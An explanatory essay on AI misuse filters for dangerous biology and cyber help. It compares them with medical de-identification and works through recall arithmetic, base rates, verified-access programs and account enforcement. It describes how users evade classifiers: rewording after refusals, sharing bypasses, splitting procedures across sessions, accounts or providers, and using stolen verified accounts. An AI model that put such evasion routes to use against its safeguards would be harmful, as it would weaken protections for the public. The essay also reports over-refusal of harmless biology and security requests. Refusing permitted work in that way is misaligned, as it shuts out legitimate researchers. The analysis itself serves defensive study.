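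The evidence that the successor misses less is encouraging but limited. If it missed as often as the older design, testers would be expected to find about four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The closest figure to recall comes from a test of a probe alone on about 7,000 stored attempts to get dangerous answers, about 1.4% of which succeeded. Some of the failed attempts would probably have failed without any filter, so the probe's recall could be below 98.6%.

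Anthropic has decided that its filters are not good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out measures to slow AI development, including a pause on the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage describing the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

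A filter can become inadequate when the model behind it improves, even if the filter's recall stays the same, because each dangerous answer it misses could do more harm. In medical de-identification, by contrast, a missed surname is no more revealing after the hospital upgrades its software.

### No list defines what is dangerous

Safe Harbor lists 18 kinds of identifier, but nobody has a comparable list of dangerous knowledge. The same facts can help a vaccine maker and an attacker. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom.

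Each company therefore writes its own definition, and the wording matters a lot. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The filter sends blocked questions to Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the policy to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Better definitions also helped when Palacios and colleagues told language models which local identifiers to remove from hospital notes.

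Recall is also harder to interpret without an agreed list of what counts as dangerous. A filter with 99% recall catches 99% of the instructions that its developer, or whoever wrote the test, labeled dangerous.

GPT-6 Astra's results differed between two testers, probably because they used different questions and had different standards for what the model should refuse. In OpenAI's biology tests, the model without any filter responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones (those with both good and harmful uses). SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, which should refuse at least as much, but it refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should. The other 17.1% were not all dangerous leaks, since SecureBio has noted that answers other than refusals vary in risk.

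### The harm is in the meaning

A researcher can still use Carol Huntington's note if a filter changes "Peter" to "David", but a dangerous procedure has no such surrogate. Deleting the name of one ingredient may achieve little if the reader can work it out from the other steps. Changing a quantity could be worse, because an expert might notice and correct it, while a student with a harmless purpose might follow it and get hurt. Anthropic's fallback is perhaps the closest equivalent because the user still gets an answer, but the fallback replaces the whole answer.

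The lack of a sensitive span also changes how the filter learns. A de-identification model trains on a label for every token, whereas Anthropic's training examples have one label for the whole exchange. The probe still has to classify an answer before the language model has finished writing it.

Suppose two answers open with the same harmless introduction to vaccines, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a different weight in training:

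weight of token t = exp(score of t) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get very little weight, so the probe can treat the opening of an answer as harmless until the answer changes direction. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight and therefore a heavy penalty, which is useful because a single flag can stop the rest of the answer.

### Harmless pieces can add up

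A user can also ask for the parts of a procedure separately. Each answer may be harmless on its own, like a patient's age or job in a clinical note. OpenAI expects some attackers to combine permitted steps from several sessions, accounts and products. A filter that reads one conversation at a time would miss this.

The risk from partial instructions is harder to measure than the risk from quasi-identifiers. A hospital can estimate how revealing a combination of details is, such as "67-year-old retired lighthouse keeper", by counting the people who match it. It can't be estimated that way for an incomplete procedure, because the missing information depends on what the reader already knows. Many parts of these procedures also appear in ordinary textbooks. A filter that blocked all of them would refuse many students and barely slow down someone with access to a library.

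### Dangerous answers are rare

Most conversations with an AI model contain nothing dangerous, which lowers a filter's precision, just as de-identification tools have lower precision on notes with few identifiers. Anthropic's successor filter refuses 500 of every million exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous and the filter caught every one, about 100 of those refusals would be correct and 400 would be mistakes.

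Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. Someone would have to read a million randomly chosen exchanges to find those 100 dangerous ones. Companies instead test their filters on invented conversations, attempts by hired testers, and selected cases. OpenAI's test of its misuse monitor, for example, combines borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples. Recall on such a collection may differ from recall in real use, much as a de-identification filter scored differently on contest records than at a new hospital.

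### Users can try again

Someone who wants a dangerous answer can reword the request after every refusal. If the filter catches each attempt with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − r^n

At 99% recall, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Higher recall helps, but more attempts can cancel the gain:

| Recall | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
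|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The same r^n gives the share of notes with no identifiers left, if n counts identifiers instead of attempts. But a note has a fixed number of identifiers, while a user can choose how many attempts to make. OpenAI uses a similar all-or-nothing score when it tests its model against attackers that adapt. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts the attacker is allowed.

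Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be much lower or higher than 63%. Sending the same request 100 times may produce the same refusal every time. Suppose 1,000 people each try 100 times. Ten of them know a method that always works, and nothing works for the rest. The filter's recall is still 99%, but only 1% of the people get through.

On the other hand, people can learn from refusals. If each attempt's chance of success rises from 1% to 2% after the first 50, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 78% instead of 63%. A person who finds a method can also share it, so others don't have to repeat those attempts.

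Recall therefore depends on what attackers have already learned. OpenAI tested its models without filters on a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts that attackers had designed to get past earlier models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of them and Astra refused 97.3%. New attacks on Astra might lower its score too. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a Fable 5 classifier blocks one known bypass more than 99% of the time, but this doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

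OpenAI expects that a novice trying to make a known biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way, so one dangerous answer may not be enough. If a filter has 99% recall, the chance of getting at least five dangerous answers in 100 independent attempts is 0.3%. A method that gets past the filter on every question would remove that protection, so Anthropic's testers look for one. They found none against the successor filter in about 1,700 hours of testing.

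### What changes when the company watches the account

A company can also limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending an account after five blocked requests. At 99% recall, the chance that someone gets an answer before the suspension is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. But someone with 20 accounts would again have 100 attempts and a 63% chance of getting an answer. So the benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and whether the company can tell that one person controls several.

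A strict limit would also catch many honest users. SecureBio found that Astra refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests. If every refusal counted toward the limit, a biologist who asked 100 such questions would reach five refusals about half the time.

Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI has several responses short of a ban, such as watching an account more closely, applying stricter blocking, or asking the user to apply for special access. Staff review some cases, and OpenAI can suspend or ban accounts that raise greater concern. It acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool". A business that offers OpenAI's model to its own customers can send OpenAI an identifier for each customer, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

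Account monitoring also helps when a user asks for dangerous instructions in harmless-looking pieces, because software can examine the user's requests together. It works less well if the user spreads the requests across several companies' models.

### Who pays for the refusals

Wrongful refusals mostly affect people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to block. Before the August update, Fable 5's filter often rerouted ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. The update fixed many of these cases, but Anthropic still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5, and says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

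In SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models, the share of harmful requests refused rose from 66.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.9% with Astra, but the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

Security researchers face a similar problem because they often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter a wider safety margin, which blocks some harmless uses, because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor. Anthropic also offers the same model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5.1, so comparing the two gives an unusually direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the gap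 to cybersecurity safeguards firing on unrelated tasks.

Such mistakes do less harm when the system falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing, because the user still gets an answer. But the people affected may be the ones who most need the stronger model.

### Access for verified users

Companies can check who is asking to reduce wrongful refusals without loosening the filter for everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of access. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos through verification programs.

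OpenAI reports how much difference verified access makes for security work. The table shows how often Astra completed three kinds of task with standard access and with Daybreak Blue, its program for verified defenders:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that demonstrates a security flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulate an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Find, analyse and patch flaws | not stated | 100% |

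OpenAI still monitors verified users and blocks the riskiest kinds of help. On a separate test covering a wider range of cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with Daybreak Blue.

Hospitals similarly let approved researchers use notes that would be too risky to publish. In both cases, part of the protection comes from knowing who the user is and being able to act if they break the rules. The checks also exclude some legitimate users. Individuals can apply for OpenAI's cybersecurity program, but its biology program is for organisations, so a scientist without an institution may be unable to get access.

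A hospital's secure environment can keep patient notes inside and let staff inspect results before releasing them, but a verified user of an AI model receives the answer directly and can copy it anywhere. Someone who steals a verified account gets the same access, so OpenAI requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security. The company can close an account later, but it can't take back answers the user has already received.
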